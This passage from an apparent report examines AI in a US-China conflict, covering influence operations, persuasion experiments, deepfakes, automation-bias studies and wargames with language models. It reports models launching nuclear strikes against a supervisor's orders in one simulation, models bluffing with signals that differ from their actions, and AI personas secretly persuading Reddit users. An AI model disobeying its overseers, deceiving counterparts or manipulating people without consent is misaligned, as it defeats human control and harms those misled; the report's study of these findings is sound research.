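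Cyberattacks would also be more useful in a war between the United States and China than in the war in Ukraine. Russia could hit Ukrainian power stations with missiles, but a Chinese missile strike on a power station in California would risk nuclear retaliation, so hacking might be the only way Chinese leaders would dare to attack the American mainland. It is uncertain whether Washington would treat a cyberattack so differently from a missile strike, especially if people died.

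The most plausible aim would be delay. In 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for five days as a precaution, although the criminals had not touched the pumps. In the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, American forces would have to move ships, fuel and ammunition across the Pacific, much of it through civilian ports and railways that depend on ordinary office software. Disabling that software for a week requires no lasting physical damage, and current models have learned to break into that kind of network.

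## Influence operations in case reports and persuasion experiments

Disabling a port's software might delay an American convoy for a week, but the convoy might never sail if Chinese propagandists persuaded American voters that Taiwan was not worth a war. Such persuasion looks more feasible now that chatbots write fluently in most languages and, in experiments, change people's opinions more than professional persuaders do. Yet most campaigns that investigators have exposed reached hardly anyone.

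### The stages of an operation

Operators of an influence campaign first make content, then publish it through false accounts or front organisations. The content has to reach real people, change what some of them believe, and through that change how those people act. If any stage fails, the work on the earlier stages is wasted.

AI makes the first two stages much cheaper. For a government to hold a million ten-minute conversations with foreign voters, human staff would need about 167,000 hours, or 83 people working full time for a year, all fluent and able to stay in character. A language model can hold thousands of such conversations at once. AI helps less with reaching people. According to LAist, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that AI increases output and improves translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution.

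OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before joining the company. Category 1 is activity on one platform that nobody else picks up. In Category 3, the content has spread on several platforms and found some real readers. In Category 4, established media have carried it, and in Category 5, public figures have responded. Category 6 means that it has led to a policy change or violence. Because the scale measures how far content spreads, a campaign can reach Category 5 without changing anyone's mind.

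Follower counts are a worse measure than the scale. One network that OpenAI banned had an X account with 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014, posted for three days and then was inactive until 2024, so the operators had probably taken over a stranger's account, along with followers who had forgotten it.

### Campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the forgeries spread far enough to draw official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian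 influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

In their most successful effort, the Russians posed as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and sent schools an email in May 2026 telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian report that one school did so. A Polish outlet covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested refusing entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

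That rating depends heavily on one politician's remark about a decades-old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. AI also contributed little, since anyone could have written the email, and the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for some events they had not caused.

AI mattered more to the Iranians. They invented seven journalists, polished long English articles about the war with the United States, and pitched the articles to editors. Nearly 100 appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write publishable English a few years earlier. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the same group's social media comments, which are the easiest to mass-produce, only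 Category 2.

In the 30 covert campaigns that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, material placed in real media usually travelled further than material posted by fake accounts. But a respectable front does not guarantee a large audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. It had research papers and a list of partners, including UNICEF, which denied any partnership. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that most of the institute's posts still drew few views and that OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3.

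### Doppelganger and the Pravda network

From 2022 a Russian campaign known as Doppelganger copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*, filled the copies with false articles, and used thousands of accounts to post links to them. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of its web addresses. In internal documents obtained by journalists, the Social Design Agency, one of the Moscow companies behind the campaign, claimed to have posted nearly 34 million comments in four months. The historian Thomas Rid drew on the documents in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) to argue that the managers presented Western exposés to their funders as proof of success. Comment counts show only that the second stage, posting the material, works.

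The Pravda network consists of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year, while its main English site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The group suspected that the operators were publishing for AI models, which learn from web pages and search them for answers. If that worked, the network could reach people without drawing them to its sites, since hundreds of millions already put questions to chatbots every week.

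In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of only 5 percent across four chatbots, which cited Pravda sites in 8 percent of answers. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard used claims it knew the network had pushed, and many of its questions either took the claim for granted or asked for an article promoting it. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly cited Pravda sites on obscure subjects that no reliable outlet had covered. Both tests used models that are now well out of date, but new models will face the same shortage of reliable sources when a story has just broken.

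### Spamouflage and GoLaxy

China's best-known campaign, Spamouflage, has been active since at least 2017. It attacked Hong Kong's protesters and has since targeted Taiwan, American politics and Chinese dissidents abroad. In 2023 Meta removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to it and called it the largest known operation of its kind, but found little sign that real people were paying attention. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) relays, without vouching for it, a claim by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts there. If that figure is roughly right, Spamouflage's small audience is even more surprising.

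AI has not obviously made influence operations more effective. In June 2026 OpenAI described a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for rising American electricity bills. This was one of two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI disclosed together and rated 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale, the lowest of its six categories. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI needs data centres and so is hardly neutral about their critics, though the company did not claim that the accounts had created the opposition.

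The GoLaxy documents suggest a more sophisticated operation. GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and employs nearly 1,000 people, according to The Record. The 399 leaked pages describe a "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System" and a large database on Taiwan (The Online Citizen, *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan*, 2026). Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who obtained the documents, concluded that the company had "apparently deployed" AI-driven propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan (Vanderbilt University, *AI propaganda has arrived*, 2025).

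GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called the reports misinformation, but it also began deleting references to its national security work from its website, according to a *New York Times* account in the AI Incident Database. The leak seems to have come from an employee angry about pay. Most of the leaked documents are undated, and the rest are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the best current models were released. A company describing its own product has a strong incentive to exaggerate, and nobody has yet matched the documents to a campaign whose audience outsiders could measure.

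### Who decides what becomes public

Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from companies and governments that chose to publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic can each monitor only their own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly use several companies' models for one campaign. A company may also prefer to publish cases in which its safeguards worked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)). However, ChatGPT did edit status reports on other covert campaigns for the same user.

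American companies and agencies also have little incentive to expose American campaigns. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military had used at least 300 fake accounts to turn Filipinos against China's Covid-19 vaccine. The published record therefore contains much more about Chinese and Russian methods than about American ones.

### Persuasion experiments

Experiments can measure whether people changed their minds, which case reports cannot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest such study. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

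The average effect was 9.4 percentage points, meaning that the average rating rose from, say, 45 to about 54, not that 9 percent of people switched sides. The estimate was 15.9 points with the best combination of model, training and instructions. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people's ratings by about 7 points, so most of the effect required no conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

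Models told simply to be persuasive had an effect of 8.3 points, and telling them to use facts and evidence raised it to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which weakens the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data and makes GoLaxy's profiles less alarming. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only 1.6 points, while special training took a small open model, of a size that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with an early version of GPT-4o.

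The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When a later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The number of claims seems to persuade people, and a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes.

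Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set newer models against people who are good at arguing:

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary internet users | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI | 9.7 |
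| AI slowed to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and could win £1,000. The AI beat them by writing 294-word replies in under a second, while they took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

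Opinions are easier to shift than votes. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that conversations with AI shifted support for candidates by around 10 points in Canada and Poland, but by only 2 to 4 points in the 2024 American presidential race, where most people had made up their minds.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The fact-heavy approach that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised. An influence operation might therefore be better at mobilising a minority than at converting the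 majority, though signing an online petition is a much smaller step than joining a riot.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked news site, before and after it began using AI to write articles. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is good field evidence on the first stage, but the persuasion result comes from survey respondents rather than the site's own readers.

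Swarms of AI personas are less well documented. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency and used ChatGPT to post and reply to one another. They noticed the network because some accounts had posted the model's refusals by mistake. More worryingly, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI personas post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. By their count, the AI comments succeeded three to six times as often as human ones, but they withheld the full study after an outcry over consent. The readers were real and unpaid, but they had asked to have their minds changed.

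### Why the experiments and the cases seem to disagree

The experimenters paid for their audience, and most campaigns fail at getting one. Suppose a campaign sends a message to a million voters, and 1 percent of them have a nine-minute conversation with an AI that moves them 9.4 points. Average opinion across the million would shift by 0.094 points, of which about 0.04 would remain after a month. Making the AI 50 percent more persuasive would raise the immediate shift only to 0.14 points, while getting 10 percent of the voters to talk would raise it to 0.94. Greater persuasive skill therefore does little to make up for a small audience. Exposure also varies far more than persuasiveness does, according to the 2026 study of expert persuaders.

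Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election and found that 1 percent of the users in their sample accounted for 70 percent of exposures to its posts. Those users were mostly strong Republicans already, and the researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in opinion or voting.

One reply is that investigators catch only the operations that fail, and the Peruvian hoax partly supports this. It had circulated for months without anyone publicly tying it to Russia, and OpenAI learned of it only because the operators used its model to write their reports. If they had used an open model on their own computers, the operation would probably still be running.

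An operation that changes the opinions of millions has to show them its messages, though its author can stay hidden. A large shift in opinion should also appear in polls, even if nobody can explain it. No company selected what the leaks from the Social Design Agency and GoLaxy revealed, and neither leak contains good evidence of a large hidden success. Hidden successes are more likely to be small and local, or aimed at a few officials whose views pollsters don't measure.

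### Deepfakes in war

A second reply is that wartime propagandists don't need to change public opinion. A few hours of confusion, or one officer who obeys a forged order, may be enough. The early record is mixed. In March 2022 hackers put a deepfake, a fake video made with AI, on a Ukrainian television channel's website. It showed President Zelenskyy telling his troops to surrender. The government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, the forgery was poor, and Zelenskyy answered with a real video the same day. In June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on stations in Russian border regions, declaring martial law and telling people to evacuate. The Kremlin denied it at once, and no mass flight followed.

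Both forgeries were aimed at the public, which could check them against other news. A forged instruction to one person is harder to check. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the senior colleagues were all deepfakes. Armed forces protect important orders with codes and separate channels, so a deepfake of a general should not be enough to trigger an attack. But a convoy also depends on port managers, shipping companies and mayors, who have no such codes.

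War also makes fakes easier to spread, because frightened people look for news. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, BBC Verify found three fake videos that together had more than 100 million views. Many people who spread fakes in that war seem to have wanted to gain followers rather than help a side win, so a state could add its own forgeries to material that already had an audience.

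### A crisis over Taiwan

*Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, by Smith and colleagues at RAND, examines the work of Li Bicheng, a Chinese military researcher who complained that earlier influence campaigns were so crude that opponents could easily identify them. According to The Washington Times (2024), RAND researchers think a newer concept, "cognitive domain operations", may replace or supplement the older "three warfares" of public opinion, psychology and law. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* quotes an American definition in which such warfare aims to influence "how, not what, people think". The term can cover anything from social media to brain-computer interfaces, so its use is better evidence of Chinese ambitions than of any particular plan.

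CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* documents PLA requests to suppliers for technology to generate and detect deepfakes. But RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024) described China's results on social media as "limited so far". The PLA is also only one of many Chinese bodies doing this work.

Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024 was a fair test of influence operations, since Beijing strongly opposed the front-runner, Lai Ching-te. Spamouflage circulated a fake recording in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the race, endorsed another candidate. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state use AI content to influence a foreign election. YouTube removed the recording before many people heard it. Lai won by about 915,000 votes, so China would have had to move some 458,000 voters from Lai to the runner-up to change the result. Even on the generous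 assumption that one AI conversation in ten moved a voter this way, China would have needed about 4.6 million conversations in an election with 14 million voters.

Chinese propaganda may have an effect even though Lai won. FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from an American think tank, reports a survey in which supporters of the two main opposition parties agreed more with Chinese-linked rumours than supporters of Lai's party did. People who got their news from influencers and fan pages, which Chinese campaigns target, also agreed more. FPRI concedes that the survey cannot establish causation. People who dislike a government tend to believe bad stories about it, whatever their source.

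These methods would suit a blockade better than they suit an election. Opinions would need to hold only for days, so it would matter little that an AI's influence fades within months. China would also need to sway only a minority. Taiwan's gas stocks are small, and a rumour that they would run out tomorrow could prompt people who were already worried to start hoarding. If someone asked a chatbot whether the coast guard had really sunk a tanker, reliable sources would have published almost nothing for it to draw on. If Washington spent a day establishing whether a video was genuine, no escort would sail that day. False reports could also reach leaders while they were watching China's nuclear forces.

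China would have to time such a campaign carefully, because Taiwanese people without power or internet connections could not read its rumours. The campaign would be more dangerous if China spread the rumours first, then cut the connections while the government in Taipei was trying to correct them. Battery radios and a practised routine for official announcements would be a cheap defence against that.

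## Crisis decisions in wargames and controlled experiments

In a crisis, an AI system may have assessed a doubtful report before it reaches a leader. A bad assessment could widen a conflict, but only if people act on it. The closest real case is the American plan to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot's mistake. One incident can't show how often officers would follow such advice, so researchers have simulated such decisions, first with soldiers and officials and later with language models playing national leaders.

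### Soldiers with a machine adviser

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, judging by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether its opinion was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

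The cadets showed less automation bias than the civilians. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates an 8.3 percent chance that a cadet would follow its advice and an 18.2 percent chance that a civilian would.

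The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures are doubtful because the study defines following advice as switching answers. A cadet who was right, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice. The study must have included rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer, because it counts 516 rounds, and the cadets had an AI adviser in only about 520 (about 44 percent of the five easier rounds each cadet played).

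A rough correction counts only the rounds in which the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. The AI should have been right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and the cadets switched in 29 of those. If their first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where they got 77 percent right, they were wrong in only about 59 of the 258 and switched about half the time. The civilians got 52 percent right in practice, and the same calculation suggests they took good advice only about a fifth of the time when they needed it. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true shares are probably lower for both groups. Aversion still looks common, but the cadets may have done better than the civilians on this error too, which the published comparison does not show.

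The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when testing was still going on, whereas the civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Training is a plausible explanation for the difference, since West Point teaches its students about AI. But the cadets took part three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become familiar, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause. An earlier study by two of them, whose 9,000 adults included the 702 civilians, found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Giving officers one short course on AI might therefore make them more likely to overtrust it.

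These results are hard to apply to war partly because the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, and anyone looking carefully at the pictures could notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more errors of automation bias when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A system that has been right every day for two years is therefore more likely to mislead a crew when it fails. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, the kind that officials suspect at Minab, because participants always gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Participants did face a real time limit, but wrong answers had no consequences for them.

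### The Israeli experiments

A much larger study used serving soldiers and a more realistic system. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage.

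*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that, in the comparison behind that finding, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

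"Aversion" means something slightly different here than it did at West Point, where each picture had a correct answer and rejecting good advice was therefore an error. Approving fewer strikes based on a machine's judgement is an error only if the machine is at least as reliable as the officers. The experiment is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a computer's judgement to a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they approve the right strikes, because they could trust the software less than they trust an intelligence officer and still trust both too much.

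The result is also hard to reconcile with accounts from Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. One explanation is that those officers worked under orders, whereas participants in the experiment had no commander telling them to accept the system's lists and no queue of further targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly say of their own work that if standing procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and testing individuals will not reveal it. Armies could therefore target recklessly even if their officers are cautious.

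According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users what lies behind a recommendation, led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully but also made them more willing to follow them. That willingness helps when the recommendation is sound, but if it rests on an old database entry, a neat list of supporting facts could make the mistake more convincing. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Before an army relies on explanations, it should test them with wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

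Other experiments suggest that how much people trust AI depends heavily on their job. The Australian Army Research Centre describes tests in which AI-generated information had no detectable effect on people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. A general at a headquarters is in a different position, because nearly all their information about a distant fleet comes through a screen.

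*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer than cadets to the people who advise presidents. The officers judged hypothetical AI systems whose features varied at random, which shows how much weight they gave each feature. They trusted AI more in strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, remained under some human control, and was governed by international rules. The survey measured stated preferences, and an officer who wants more human control may not get it during a reported missile attack.

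### Crisis games with human players

None of those experiments included an opponent who could respond. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two crisis games from early 2023 that appeared to include one. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led Green State, a nuclear power, in a dispute between its ally Orange State and a nuclear rival, Purple State. The game used invented countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or the United States.

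The designers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other group knew that Purple had AI systems but not how it used them. Purple's moves followed a script, so both groups faced the same provocations whatever the players did.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. Purple then fired missiles at Orange's bases and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the last round, Purple struck Green's bomber bases, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green hit back.

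Most comparisons between the groups showed no statistically significant difference. Over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of response at the start, the average severity of their choices was similar, and they judged the risk of nuclear escalation about equally high. The exception came in the last round, when players who knew about Purple's AI mostly chose limited strikes that left room for a settlement, while those who did not know hit harder with conventional weapons, hoping to shock Purple into stopping.

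CSIS takes the lack of other differences as evidence against the view that AI inherently makes crises more dangerous, but the games were too small to support that. With about 15 players in each group, a standard test would usually detect a rise from 25 to 75 percent in the share choosing a harsh response. It would miss a rise from 25 to 45 percent, which would be alarming in a real crisis, about four times out of five. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games did not test how people would treat a rival without it. No player had an AI adviser, either.

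The one statistically significant result deserves the same caution, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test. But the result does fit Fearon's argument about private information, which holds that a government that cannot judge its rival's strength may test it by force. If larger games confirm the result, great powers would have a reason to tell each other something about where they use AI, even if they keep the details secret.

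The players' discussions may be more useful than the statistics. Both groups wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors to the area, and both worried that Purple's warning software might read this as preparation for an attack. Some players who did not know how Purple used AI feared that cutting its communications would make its software's advice worse, because it would be using old data. Attacking an enemy's data links is a normal opening move in modern war, and it could leave the enemy's leaders with confident but outdated recommendations. Armed forces could check for this specific route to inadvertent escalation.

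*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used a RAND wargame to study deterrence when players have autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This is a poor signal because a rival cannot see a software setting and may learn of it only when the weapon fires. One game shows that inadvertent escalation is possible but not how often it would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommended running more games.

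Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution later built a game around a US-China crisis near Taiwan in which American forces had AI-enabled weapons. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts decided how to respond. Researchers also gave the same crisis to language models, and the game became best known for those results.

### Language models in the leader's chair

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the experts' decisions with those of models available at the time. The models and the experts chose broadly similar responses, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes in the scenario or in how the researchers asked for a decision affected their choices. When a model had to invent a discussion among several advisers, the advisers agreed far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated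 team's decisions, though it would presumably affect a real team's.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) let five models run countries, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five models escalated significantly at the start, sometimes suddenly and with no pattern the researchers could predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear ones were rare. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results. In its simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

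Those early models are obsolete, and most of the experiments gave them little chance to learn about an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players lead fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

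On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

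Payne could measure bluffing because signals were separate from actions. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At the middle levels, it went further than it had signalled in 70 percent of cases, and its opponents didn't adjust even though they had access to the record. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time at any level, so its opponents came to treat its signals as unreliable.

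The table gives Payne's results for each model. The first four rows show how often a model reached each level in the 14 times it played a side, counting both sides when it played itself. The last two rows cover only games against other models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
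| Threatened strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Accounts of the study often repeat the figure of 95 percent, which refers to two different results in the paper. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield, in 95 percent of games (20 of 21), and both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, although one published critique gives 95 percent for that as well. The only game without tactical use seems to have been one in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

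All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models reached it three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. In one of those cases, it had shown restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident turned them into an attack on the whole country, a risk that any plan for limited nuclear war should allow for.

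Threats seldom made an opponent back down. After nuclear-level actions, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting position, in 6.9 percent of its choices.

### Deadlines and the rules of the game

Deadlines had the most striking effect. The models were told when the contest would end in 12 of the 21 games. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 avoided escalation and lost every game against another model. With one, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear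 attack and won.

Payne suggests that training with human feedback, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that the certainty of defeat could override. This is plausible, but Payne could not examine the training. The evidence that deadlines affected GPT-5.2's behavior is also thin. If they made no difference, a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the others, including fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, either of which might have encouraged escalation by itself.

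Even so, the result matters for testing models before a military staff uses them. A model that seems cautious in a test without a time limit might be less cautious in a crisis when it has ten minutes to answer. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would be an inexpensive way to check. The test should also include human players, because Payne's study had none and leaders facing certain defeat have gambled too.

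The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a side that held back against an aggressive opponent steadily lost territory. A model may therefore have escalated because that was a way to win. Real leaders can also lose their cities, families and place in history, and it is hard to give a computer program an equivalent reason to hold back.

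Payne reports that in all of the games about a shift in power, the models argued for acting before the opportunity passed. This resembles the preventive motive in Fearon's theory. However, the instructions had told the rising power that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted that line when explaining its choices. The games therefore show that models can follow the logic of preventive war when given its premises, but they are poor evidence that a model would supply those premises itself.

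### Data about models, data about people

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that contests between AI models are not wargames, because they produce data about the models, whereas wargames are used to study human judgement. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie runs a risk and security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that human players bring habits from their careers, knowledge they may never have put into words and different attitudes to risk, and that the discussion after the game is valuable because players can explain what they were thinking.

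They are also not surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few explosions. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text therefore learns from the threats but not from the private doubts. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by training a model on more cautious texts and comparing its play.

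Payne claims that models could help researchers study human crises, provided that researchers first learn where models reason as people do. The comparison with the 214 experts is discouraging, since a model that plays a pacifist and a sociopath the same way cannot stand in for a cabinet whose members disagree. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, play devil's advocate and search the transcripts afterwards, which seems a better use of them for now.

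Payne also claims that armed forces need to know how models behave because they are starting to use them. Data about models is the kind of evidence this requires. American forces used Claude with Maven to rank targets in operations in Venezuela as well as Iran, according to Georgia Tech (2026), and Hegseth's strategy calls for AI agents to help plan whole campaigns. A model's habits can matter even if it does not control nuclear weapons. For example, a model that never suggests a concession could narrow a president's choices if it drafts the list of options.

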